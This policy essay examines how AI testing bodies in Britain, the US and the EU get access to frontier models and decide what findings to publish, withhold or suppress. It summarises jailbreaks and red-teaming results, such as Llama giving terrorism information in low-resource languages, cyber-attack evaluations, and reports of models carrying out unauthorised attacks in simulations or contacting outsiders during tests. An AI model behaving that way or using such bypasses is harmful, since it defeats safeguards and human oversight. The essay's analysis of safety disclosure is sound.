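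Depending on developers for access does not always silence evaluators. The institute named both developers, although it depends on both. The report was also awkward for the institute, because its researchers took three days to notice the activity.

The claim holds only in a weaker form. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents of their own, so the report damaged them less than it would have a month earlier. The models had also contacted outsiders, any of whom could have gone public, and the institute would have looked much worse if it had said nothing. Deciding whether to publish would be harder if only the institute and the developer knew about a serious flaw. Since UK AISI keeps much of its research private, outsiders cannot tell how often it has faced that choice or what it did.

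The institute has continued to publish conclusions unwelcome to AI companies. Its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But the letter is better evidence of independence from companies than from government, because the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish it, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* recorded.

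A company might also punish the testers afterwards. On 1 September, weeks after the August report, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not explained its decision when the article appeared.

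The evidence that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was retaliation for the August report is weak, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. At about the same time, OpenAI, whose model also appeared in the report, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In August OpenAI had also responded to incidents in outside cyber tests by promising steps to let independent labs keep evaluating its models safely. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's model had behaved worse. Still, pressure from Washington explains Anthropic's decision better than anger at the report does.

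### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

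The security argument has some force. If a new model can find unrepaired flaws in computer networks, each additional organisation that holds it adds a risk of theft or accident, and American agencies may want to repair their own systems first. UK AISI's August report did not help its case, because the incidents happened during its own tests. A short review would also do the British testers little harm. But if it lasted until the model's release or beyond, they would lose the chance to warn anyone beforehand.

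The companies could not easily refuse. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, described a choice between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced testing bodies and displeasing the Trump White House. The US government had shown earlier in the year that it could block foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and said it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad as soon as possible.

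UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, acknowledging that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He said it still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. These relationships, he wrote, let the institute test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a more modest claim than having every important model. Testing such a range may be enough to track what AI in general can do, because rival models tend to have similar abilities, but it is not enough to find a particular model's faults, since testing Astra's safeguards reveals little about those of Mythos 5.1.

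On 7 September the chair of the Commons business committee complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Three days earlier the chair of the science committee had written to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

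Access improved in October. Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

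The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. UK AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. This separation might preserve the informal cooperation between UK AISI's testers and the companies, since the testers would not issue the orders.

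A British law would still have limited reach. As the committee noted, most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could decline to sell it there, or the White House could tell the company not to comply.

### The EU's legal right to test

The EU AI Office does not have to bargain in the same way. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check whether the developer is obeying the law if the documents the Office has obtained are insufficient. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever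 is higher.

When the EU's AI Office demands access to a model under the AI Act, the company cannot insist on a veto over the findings in return. A company that wants to sell its next model in Europe also cannot threaten to withhold that model from the Office. But the Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so the Office probably could not use it to obtain a model that the developer supplies only to American organisations.

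Having legal power also does not give a government the staff to use it. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) praised UK AISI's expertise and speed and the EU's enforcement power, and argued that governments need both.

A right to test also does not include a right to publish everything. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, source code, and its own inspections and investigations. Neither article obliges the AI Office to publish an evaluation. If the Office had made the hospital finding, it could probably publish a summary without revealing a trade secret. But if the finding were also evidence in a case against the developer, the Office would have a legal reason to keep it private during the investigation, while hospitals might still be using the model.

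## Findings that are dangerous to publish

Companies and regulators keep findings private to protect trade secrets or legal cases. Testing bodies also withhold findings to protect the public, because an accurate report on a dangerous model can help someone carry out an attack. This is their best reason for secrecy, but outsiders can rarely check whether it applies, so officials can also use it to hide worse ones.

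### How a report can help an attacker

To learn how much a model could help a terrorist, testers have to draw that help out of it by defeating its safeguards, giving it tools and rephrasing their questions until it produces its best answers. A full record of this work is close to a set of instructions. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which considers what the British and American institutes should give their foreign counterparts, Thurnherr (2025) warned that a leak of detailed testing methods could help malicious actors bring out the same capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

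A report on a weak safeguard can do harm even sooner. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of research on more than 30 systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse by exploiting a publicly known weakness. Defeating the other's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. If UK AISI had published that attack before the developer blocked it, anyone could have used it without the hours of work needed to develop it.

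The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people have already downloaded, so a published attack on the model will work for as long as anyone keeps one of those copies.

When a testing body is unsure whether a finding is safe to publish, it has good reason to withhold it, because it can still publish later but cannot undo publication. This reason is not decisive, because people may come to harm in the meantime for lack of a warning.

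### The four parts of a finding

Most findings can be published in part. The finding about the hospital network has four parts. The first is that AI models can help plan such an attack. The second is how large the risk is, for example that the model produced a workable plan in four attempts out of ten. The third is which model was tested. The fourth is how the testers produced the result, including the prompts that got past the safeguards.

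Attackers gain little from learning that the risk exists, since anyone planning to attack a hospital has probably thought of asking a chatbot. Knowing the size of the risk is more useful to them. Thurnherr pointed out that an estimate of how well a model supports a particular kind of misuse could encourage someone to seek unauthorised access to it. But attackers can often estimate this by experimenting, while hospitals rarely have the staff to run their own tests. Hospitals therefore usually gain more than attackers do when an evaluation body publishes the size of the risk.

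Naming the model does much more harm if attackers can use it. UK AISI found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a list of their names would show attackers where to start. The New York Times cautiously left the chatbot unnamed in its account of the anthrax test.

The method behind a dangerous finding is usually the most dangerous part to publish and the part the public needs least. A hospital can install updates and restrict access to its network without seeing the prompts used in the evaluation. But other researchers need the method to check the result, so withholding it makes errors harder to correct.

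AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Keeping methods secret may lengthen this period. But defenders can use that time only if they know that a risk exists and roughly how serious it is, so security is a reason to publish the warning as well as to withhold the method.

The four parts are sometimes hard to separate, so even a short summary may be unsafe to publish. "This model can help make a pathogen" reveals little, but a sentence that also named the pathogen and an overlooked way of making it would hint at the method.

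*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by UK AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, provides some experimental evidence for this worry. It tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. The agents received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the full paper or only its abstract. They had no internet access. On a tool that designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% of the original tool's score from the abstract and 109.5% from the full paper. Attempts on this tool cost about $19 on average.

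The results are weaker than they sound because the researchers supplied the training data, which an attacker might not have, and scored only selected functions. They also found moderate evidence that the agents remembered published material. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on it by looking up known protein structures. An abstract also outlines how a tool works, unlike a bare warning about a model. The study gives good reason to be careful with outlines of methods, but it is weak evidence that announcing a risk is dangerous.

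### Ways to withhold part of a finding

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its May 2025 research agenda that its work was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its research objectives and methods. It left out the details of its work on "dual-use science", which covers AI that is useful for both legitimate and harmful research. It was more open about its work on crime, and included a sample test question about how to hide embezzlement from auditors.

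Seven months later, the Trends Report included results on biology and chemistry. The institute could evidently publish how capable the models were without revealing how it had tested them. Secrecy about objectives is harder for outsiders to assess, because they cannot ask about the results of a project they have never heard of.

Testing bodies have several techniques for publishing less than everything.

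| Technique | What the public learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until repair | Potentially everything, but later | The weakness, until the developer has fixed it |
| Aggregated or anonymised results | That a risk exists and roughly how large it is | Which model shows it, and the method |
| Scores without methods | That a risk exists, how large it is, and which model shows it | The method |
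| Public summary with a restricted annex | Whatever the summary includes | The annex, except for approved readers |
| Classification | Often nothing | The whole finding, except for readers with security clearance |

**Delay until repair** comes from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has fixed it. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI supported a similar approach for AI safeguards. They thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's new bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws, could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

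Delaying publication is useful only if the developer receives the report and acts on it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws and that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. UK AISI has direct contacts at the largest developers, so the lack of a reliable channel probably matters more when it tests a smaller company's product.

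Delaying publication also works badly for findings about dangerous capabilities. A developer can block a jailbreak in a few days, but a model's skill at hacking has no obvious fix. If a testing body waited for the model to lose that skill, it might never publish.

UK AISI mainly used **aggregated or anonymised results** in the Trends Report. It wrote in the appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." In the comparison of safeguards, it identified the system that took seven hours to break only as "Model B".

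The public still learned a lot. UK AISI reported that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* that AI made this "almost five times more likely", a slight misreading because odds are not the same as likelihood. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, a rate 2.7 times as high. Readers could catch the mistake without seeing the protocols because UK AISI had published the type of statistic and its margin of error (2.8 to 7.9).

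But the report did not identify which recent systems were much easier to break than others, so customers could not use it to choose a safer product.

Publishing **scores without methods** lets a testing body name the model it tested. UK AISI did this in April 2026 with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports how Anthropic's model performed on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that it would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

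UK AISI also said that these results could not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network there, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

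The post helped defenders by advising organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It contained no working attack, and naming the model helped attackers very little, since most of them had no access to it. UK AISI described the simulation in a separate paper, so other experts could judge the test's design.

Naming the model also let readers see how quickly it improved, because UK AISI published its earlier and later scores under the same name. In May, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder noted that it also completed the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

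UK AISI sometimes discloses its methods. In February 2026, for example, it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It evidently decides case by case what to disclose, so the quality of those decisions matters.

**A public summary with a restricted annex** lets selected experts see what the public cannot. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Under delayed release, researchers immediately say that the material exists and why they are withholding it. The paper compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and harmful side effects but keep the manufacturing process secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*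 (2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive details that are not central to the results when they share material with evaluators.

UK AISI already has several groups of readers. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings inform the government's dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Readers who know that an annex exists can ask for access or a second opinion, but under this arrangement, readers who have seen only the public summary may think it is complete.

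**Classification** restricts information to people with security clearance and a need to see it. It is justified when even a general warning would give attackers an important idea. But it keeps the finding from most of the people who could spot a mistake in it or use it to protect themselves, such as the manager of a hospital network, who is unlikely to have clearance.

### When security is a cover for embarrassment

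Suppose a minister's department has just bought the model that produced the hospital plan, and the minister blocks the report, citing security. Publishing it might help an attacker and would certainly embarrass the minister, so even the minister may not know which worry mattered more.

How much the minister withholds is a useful clue to whether danger is the real reason. If only the prompts are dangerous, a reviewer can remove them and publish the rest. A minister who withholds the whole report should be able to explain why the general warning is dangerous too.

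Companies sometimes make it hard to tell why they have withheld information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish information about its models while minimising information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. Someone who found a gap in the company's report could not tell which reason explained it. The assessment recommended that the company decide its redaction criteria in advance and describe them in more detail, to reduce its discretion. Muthupandiyan and colleagues were clearer, stating that they gave one of their biological tools a generic label because of commercial sensitivity.

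*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that an exception for information hazards can become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee complete a written form before restricting anything. The members would have to state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction would be enough, what level of disclosure they had chosen, and when they would review the decision. Any omission would itself be a reason to reject the restriction. The form would make it difficult for a minister to restrict a finding only because it was embarrassing, since the minister would have to describe a plausible attacker.

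The date for reviewing a decision to withhold a finding matters because the finding often stops being dangerous and stops being embarrassing at different times. Once the developer has blocked a jailbreak, the security case for hiding it is much weaker, but it may embarrass the minister until the next election. A minister who still wants secrecy after the fix needs a new reason. Asking for a new reason after a fix doesn't work for instructions for making a weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades.

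The written form also depends on the honesty of the people who complete it. The paper therefore proposes including a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They would sign a public record listing the types of material withheld, and anyone could appeal to a new committee with at least half its members uninvolved in the original decision. The procedure is meant for research groups and companies. In government, a minister could overrule the committee unless the law prevented it, but would have to do so against the advice of named experts.

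Comparing how a body treats good and bad results over time can help show whether it withholds findings for security reasons. If it publishes detailed scores when a model does well, but cites security to withhold them when a model tested in the same way does badly, security is probably not the real reason. The same comparison would help outsiders judge the national security concerns reported when the White House stopped CAISI's assessments.

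AISI's public record is fairly good by this measure. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models at hacking. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also disclosed the serious incident in its own tests.

The Trends Report is less even-handed. UK AISI named OpenAI and Anthropic in its examples of safeguards that had contributed to progress, but it did not name the system that an expert broke in ten minutes. Computer Weekly followed the same emphasis in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, although the article also reported that every system had some vulnerability. UK AISI wrote that it left out names because it wanted to show general trends and not compare developers. Concern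 about misuse could also justify the uneven naming, since naming a strong defence helps attackers less than naming a weak one, but UK AISI cited misuse only as its reason for withholding methods and the details of high-risk tests.

Outsiders can check whether results are treated equally only if they know the results exist. A public list of completed tests, without scores, would give them a starting point.

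### Whether outsiders can check a secret

Security officials can reply, with good reason, that outsiders would have to see a finding to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish, and that showing it to them could cause the harm the officials want to prevent. Even a detailed public reason for withholding it might give something away. An attacker who read "We withheld this because it describes a cheap substitute for a controlled chemical" would know what to look for.

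*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that publishing the existence of a restriction and its basic rationale makes the decision open to audit without revealing the secret. This is only partly right. Readers could check that a committee met, that its members were independent and that they set a date for reconsidering. They could not check whether the members were right about the danger, and honest experts who follow every step can still be too cautious.

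When a finding is too dangerous to publish, someone who has access to it and does not answer to the minister, such as a legislator with security clearance, has to check its substance. The public would still have to trust that person's judgement, but that person would have much less reason to mislead them.

When a restriction ends, outsiders can also read the finding and judge more directly whether it was ever dangerous. If it only showed that a government department had made a bad purchase, they will have good reason to doubt the next appeal to security from the reviewer who restricted it. If a finding can never be released safely, as with some weapon recipes, outsiders can't make this check, and the public will have to rely on whoever has clearance to read it.

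## How governments steer research and stop reports

Governments can avoid embarrassing findings by choosing what their testers study, long before a reviewer has to decide whether to restrict them. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their testing bodies and changed what they work on, and they announced these changes openly. Decisions to stop reports are harder to trace, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources.

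### Changing the subjects

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crime and security threats to British citizens. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) included child sexual abuse among the security risks he wanted the new name to reflect.

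The government also dropped a subject, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Research on bias might involve testing, for example, whether a model that screens job applications marks down people with foreign names.

Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 founding paper, in which ministers made bias an early priority. They could still be true of the researchers' daily work. A small team may have listed bias as a priority but done little about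 it, in which case the government withdrew a promise without cancelling much work.

Outside experts were not reassured. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, partly welcomed the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because military uses of AI need scrutiny. But she warned that superficial testing could clear military systems before they were ready. A government that wants quick tests can therefore add a subject to the research agenda and still learn little about it.

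The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American change on 3 June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick's reasons were more openly political than Kyle's. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". It would also investigate "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

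The phrase "demonstrable risks" can exclude a subject without naming it. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model would resist being shut down. Nobody has demonstrated that risk in the model yet, because doing so would require the test. A director can approve the project as a search for a demonstrable risk or reject it as speculation, depending on whether they like it. Research on cyberattacks and weapons was probably safe from rejection, because Lutnick had given both as examples of demonstrable risks.

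Some observers thought that little had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and keep working with its other AI programmes. Little does seem to have changed in tests of hacking and weapons.

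But the new priorities did affect CAISI's dealings with companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The terms on which testers get access to a model may therefore depend on the priorities of whichever government is in power.

In that plan, the administration also told NIST to revise its AI risk framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and manage the dangers of AI. NIST was to remove terms including "misinformation", "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate change", according to The Decoder.

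Removing a word from a guide can affect what testers find, even though it doesn't forbid any test, because testers often take their list of failures from such guides. If NIST removes misinformation from the list, a team that relies on it will have no reason to count a model's invented story about a polling station as a failure, so the team's report will contain no findings about misinformation that anyone could suppress.

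### Questions that nobody asks

A suppressed report leaves evidence. Journalists can find the people who wrote it, courts can demand their superiors' emails about it, and somebody may have kept a draft.

When a director turns down a project, the only trace may be a rejected proposal, and researchers who already know that a subject is unwelcome may never write one. Suppose a team wonders whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. If the team runs the test and a minister blocks the report, a journalist can still look for the result, but if nobody runs the test, nobody, including the minister, learns whether the model has this problem.

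Steering a team away from a test can do more harm than blocking its report, because a team that has run the test can still warn the developer, who may fix the model.

Governments have good reasons to choose what these bodies study. UK AISI cannot study everything, and voters may reasonably want it to put biological weapons ahead of bias. University researchers can test released models for bias without security clearance, but few can safely test whether a model helps to make a pathogen. These reasons make the British decision defensible, although universities cannot test a model for bias before its release.

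The British government also announced what it was dropping, so critics could object at once. If it had kept bias as a stated research topic but stopped funding the work without saying so, they would have had no announcement to quote.

### The unpublished NIST report

The best-known suppressed report in this field came from a red-teaming exercise in October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it. The first stage was held online as part of a NIST pilot programme and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers.

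Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to the second stage, at a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder, the targets were Meta's Llama language model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The companies had applied to have their systems attacked. The Decoder reported about 40 researchers, perhaps because it counted people other than the invited attackers.

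The attackers were a mixed group. One, who wrote about the event in *Red Teaming 2*, had a doctorate in the humanities and was surprised that developers now had to worry about people with such skills. This participant met staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office, and engineers from Microsoft and Meta. Some officials and companies could therefore have learned of the weaknesses at the event.

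The organisers asked the attackers to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk and to judge whether the categories were useful. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, which applies the agency's risk framework to generative AI.

The participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The participants also reported that NIST had defined some of its categories too vaguely to be useful.

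The number 139 is hard to interpret without the report. It could include many small variations on a few tricks, and it does not show how often each one worked or how much harm it could do. The criticism of NIST's categories might have been more useful to the public, because companies that use the framework to manage their own risks could have learned which parts were hard to apply. Nine months after the exercise, the administration ordered NIST to revise the framework, and outsiders had to judge the revision without this evidence.

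The participants finished their report, and one of them wrote in *unofficial publication* that the report documented the methods they had used. Accounts differ on why it never appeared. The sources who spoke to Wired in August 2025 mostly said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. All of these explanations come from sources Wired did not name or from guesswork.

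Trump was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, twelve weeks after the exercise. Under the main explanation, if officials decided before the inauguration to hold the report back, they were still working for President Biden and didn't need an order from the new administration. They only had to guess what their next superiors would dislike. Trump's appointees could have released the report after the inauguration, but seven months later they had not done so.

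The former NIST employee told Wired that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. The report may therefore have gone unpublished without anyone deciding to suppress it. It may still have been waiting for approval when the government changed, and new officials had little reason to approve a study that their predecessors had commissioned.

NIST may have had two other motives, though neither appears in The Decoder's summary of what Wired's sources said. The report criticised the agency's own framework, which may have embarrassed the people who had to clear it. It also described working attacks, including some on Llama, and Meta cannot fix copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. That would have been a good reason to remove the prompts, but not to withhold the criticism of the framework, which could not have helped an attacker.

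Humane Intelligence, which was not a government body, published an account of the exercise a year later, but Kennedy and colleagues described only how the exercise was designed. They called the results "scientifically significant" without listing them, and they referred to their partner in the second stage as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". Wired's article had already linked NIST to the event.

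### CAISI in 2026

Officials stopped one report in the NIST case. In 2026 they restricted a class of reports, along with information about the testing system. Some of these events are on the public record, and others are based on what unnamed people told reporters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About April | Lutnick invites two White House officials to help run CAISI | One unnamed Commerce Department official |
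| May | The Commerce Department announces new testing agreements and then deletes the announcement | Public record, but only unnamed sources say who ordered the deletion |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | Public record |
| June | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 31 July | The White House finishes a testing framework and keeps it secret | The government's own list of withheld records |
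| August | Members of Congress ask for explanations | A public letter on related restrictions, and a news report on the halt |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release any of its records on the framework | Letter to the organisation that requested them |
| October and November | CAISI officials are to answer to White House offices | Unnamed sources in two news reports |

### The deleted announcement

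The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. By the following Monday the page was gone. Its link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to a request for comment.

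In June, anonymous sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while the White House completed an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. This is plausible because CAISI had presented itself as the place where companies bring unreleased models for testing, and the order was about to give other agencies a large part in that work.

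The deletion hid very little, because a press-release service had already published the full text, which contained no test results. It matters mainly because the White House reportedly ordered it. If the Journal's sources were right, the White House was already deciding what CAISI could tell the public a month before it stopped the assessments.

### The June order and the halt

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, Trump asked companies to submit their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Hickok (2026) explained in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would design a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models the order covered. The NSA's director would decide whether each model had crossed the threshold.

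Hickok accepted that classification has a purpose here, because an adversary who saw the test could work out which attacks the government could detect. But she objected that Trump had provided no other way to check the process. He had not required an unclassified summary for Congress or given a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many security staff at companies that run power grids or hospitals would not learn the results either.

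The following week the Journal reported, citing "people familiar with the matter", that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The sources said that Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in testing, and that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Other officials resented his growing influence and thought Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

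These claims about motives deserve some caution, because people who lose an argument inside government have a reason to describe the winners as power-hungry. The claim that someone told CAISI to stop is better supported. In the statement that the Journal printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny it. She praised Cairncross's work and said that "the entire administration is working closely together". Five months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

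Cairncross may also have had more authority over CAISI than the Journal's story suggests. According to CNA, an unnamed senior Commerce Department official told The Information in October that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to manage the centre jointly with him. If so, Cairncross was helping to run CAISI, with the Commerce Secretary's consent, before he helped to silence it. No second source has confirmed the account, and the official may have wanted to show that Lutnick had not lost control of his agency.

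The administration seems to have given no public reason for the halt itself, but there is a reasonable case for a pause. The government was about to decide which facts about a model's hacking ability to classify. If CAISI had published detailed scores in the meantime, it might have revealed something the NSA would have wanted to protect a month later, and nobody could have taken the information back. Two agencies might also have given the public different verdicts on the same model. Anthropic's Mythos had recently shown that such verdicts could matter a great deal to people defending computer networks.

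This argument supports a short pause for reports on hacking. It is weaker for CAISI's other work, since the test Trump ordered measures hacking ability and does not cover, for example, whether a model refuses questions about biology. It also weakens with time. The Journal's sources said the halt would last while the government implemented the order. The White House finished its testing framework at the end of July, but CAISI had not resumed regular publication by November.

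CAISI also lost influence in other ways over the summer. In June the White House left it out of the AI section of a national security memo. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

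### The secret testing framework

The June order required a testing framework, which officials finished on time but did not publish. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still secret.

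The White House argued that some parts of the process had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could involve classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson went further, saying that the fact that something was unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This amounts to claiming a general right to withhold documents without having to show that they could help an attacker.

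Semafor's columnist offered a better defence. He thought the government had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, though he agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence and pointed out that nobody accepts them for medicines or cars. In his view, the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what new models can do. This could help it attack and defend computer networks, and any government would want to keep that knowledge private.

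This is a good reason to keep the test results secret, at least for hacking, but not the rules. A company could learn whether its next model falls under the framework, and a customer could learn who will get the model first, without finding out anything about the government's hacking plans.

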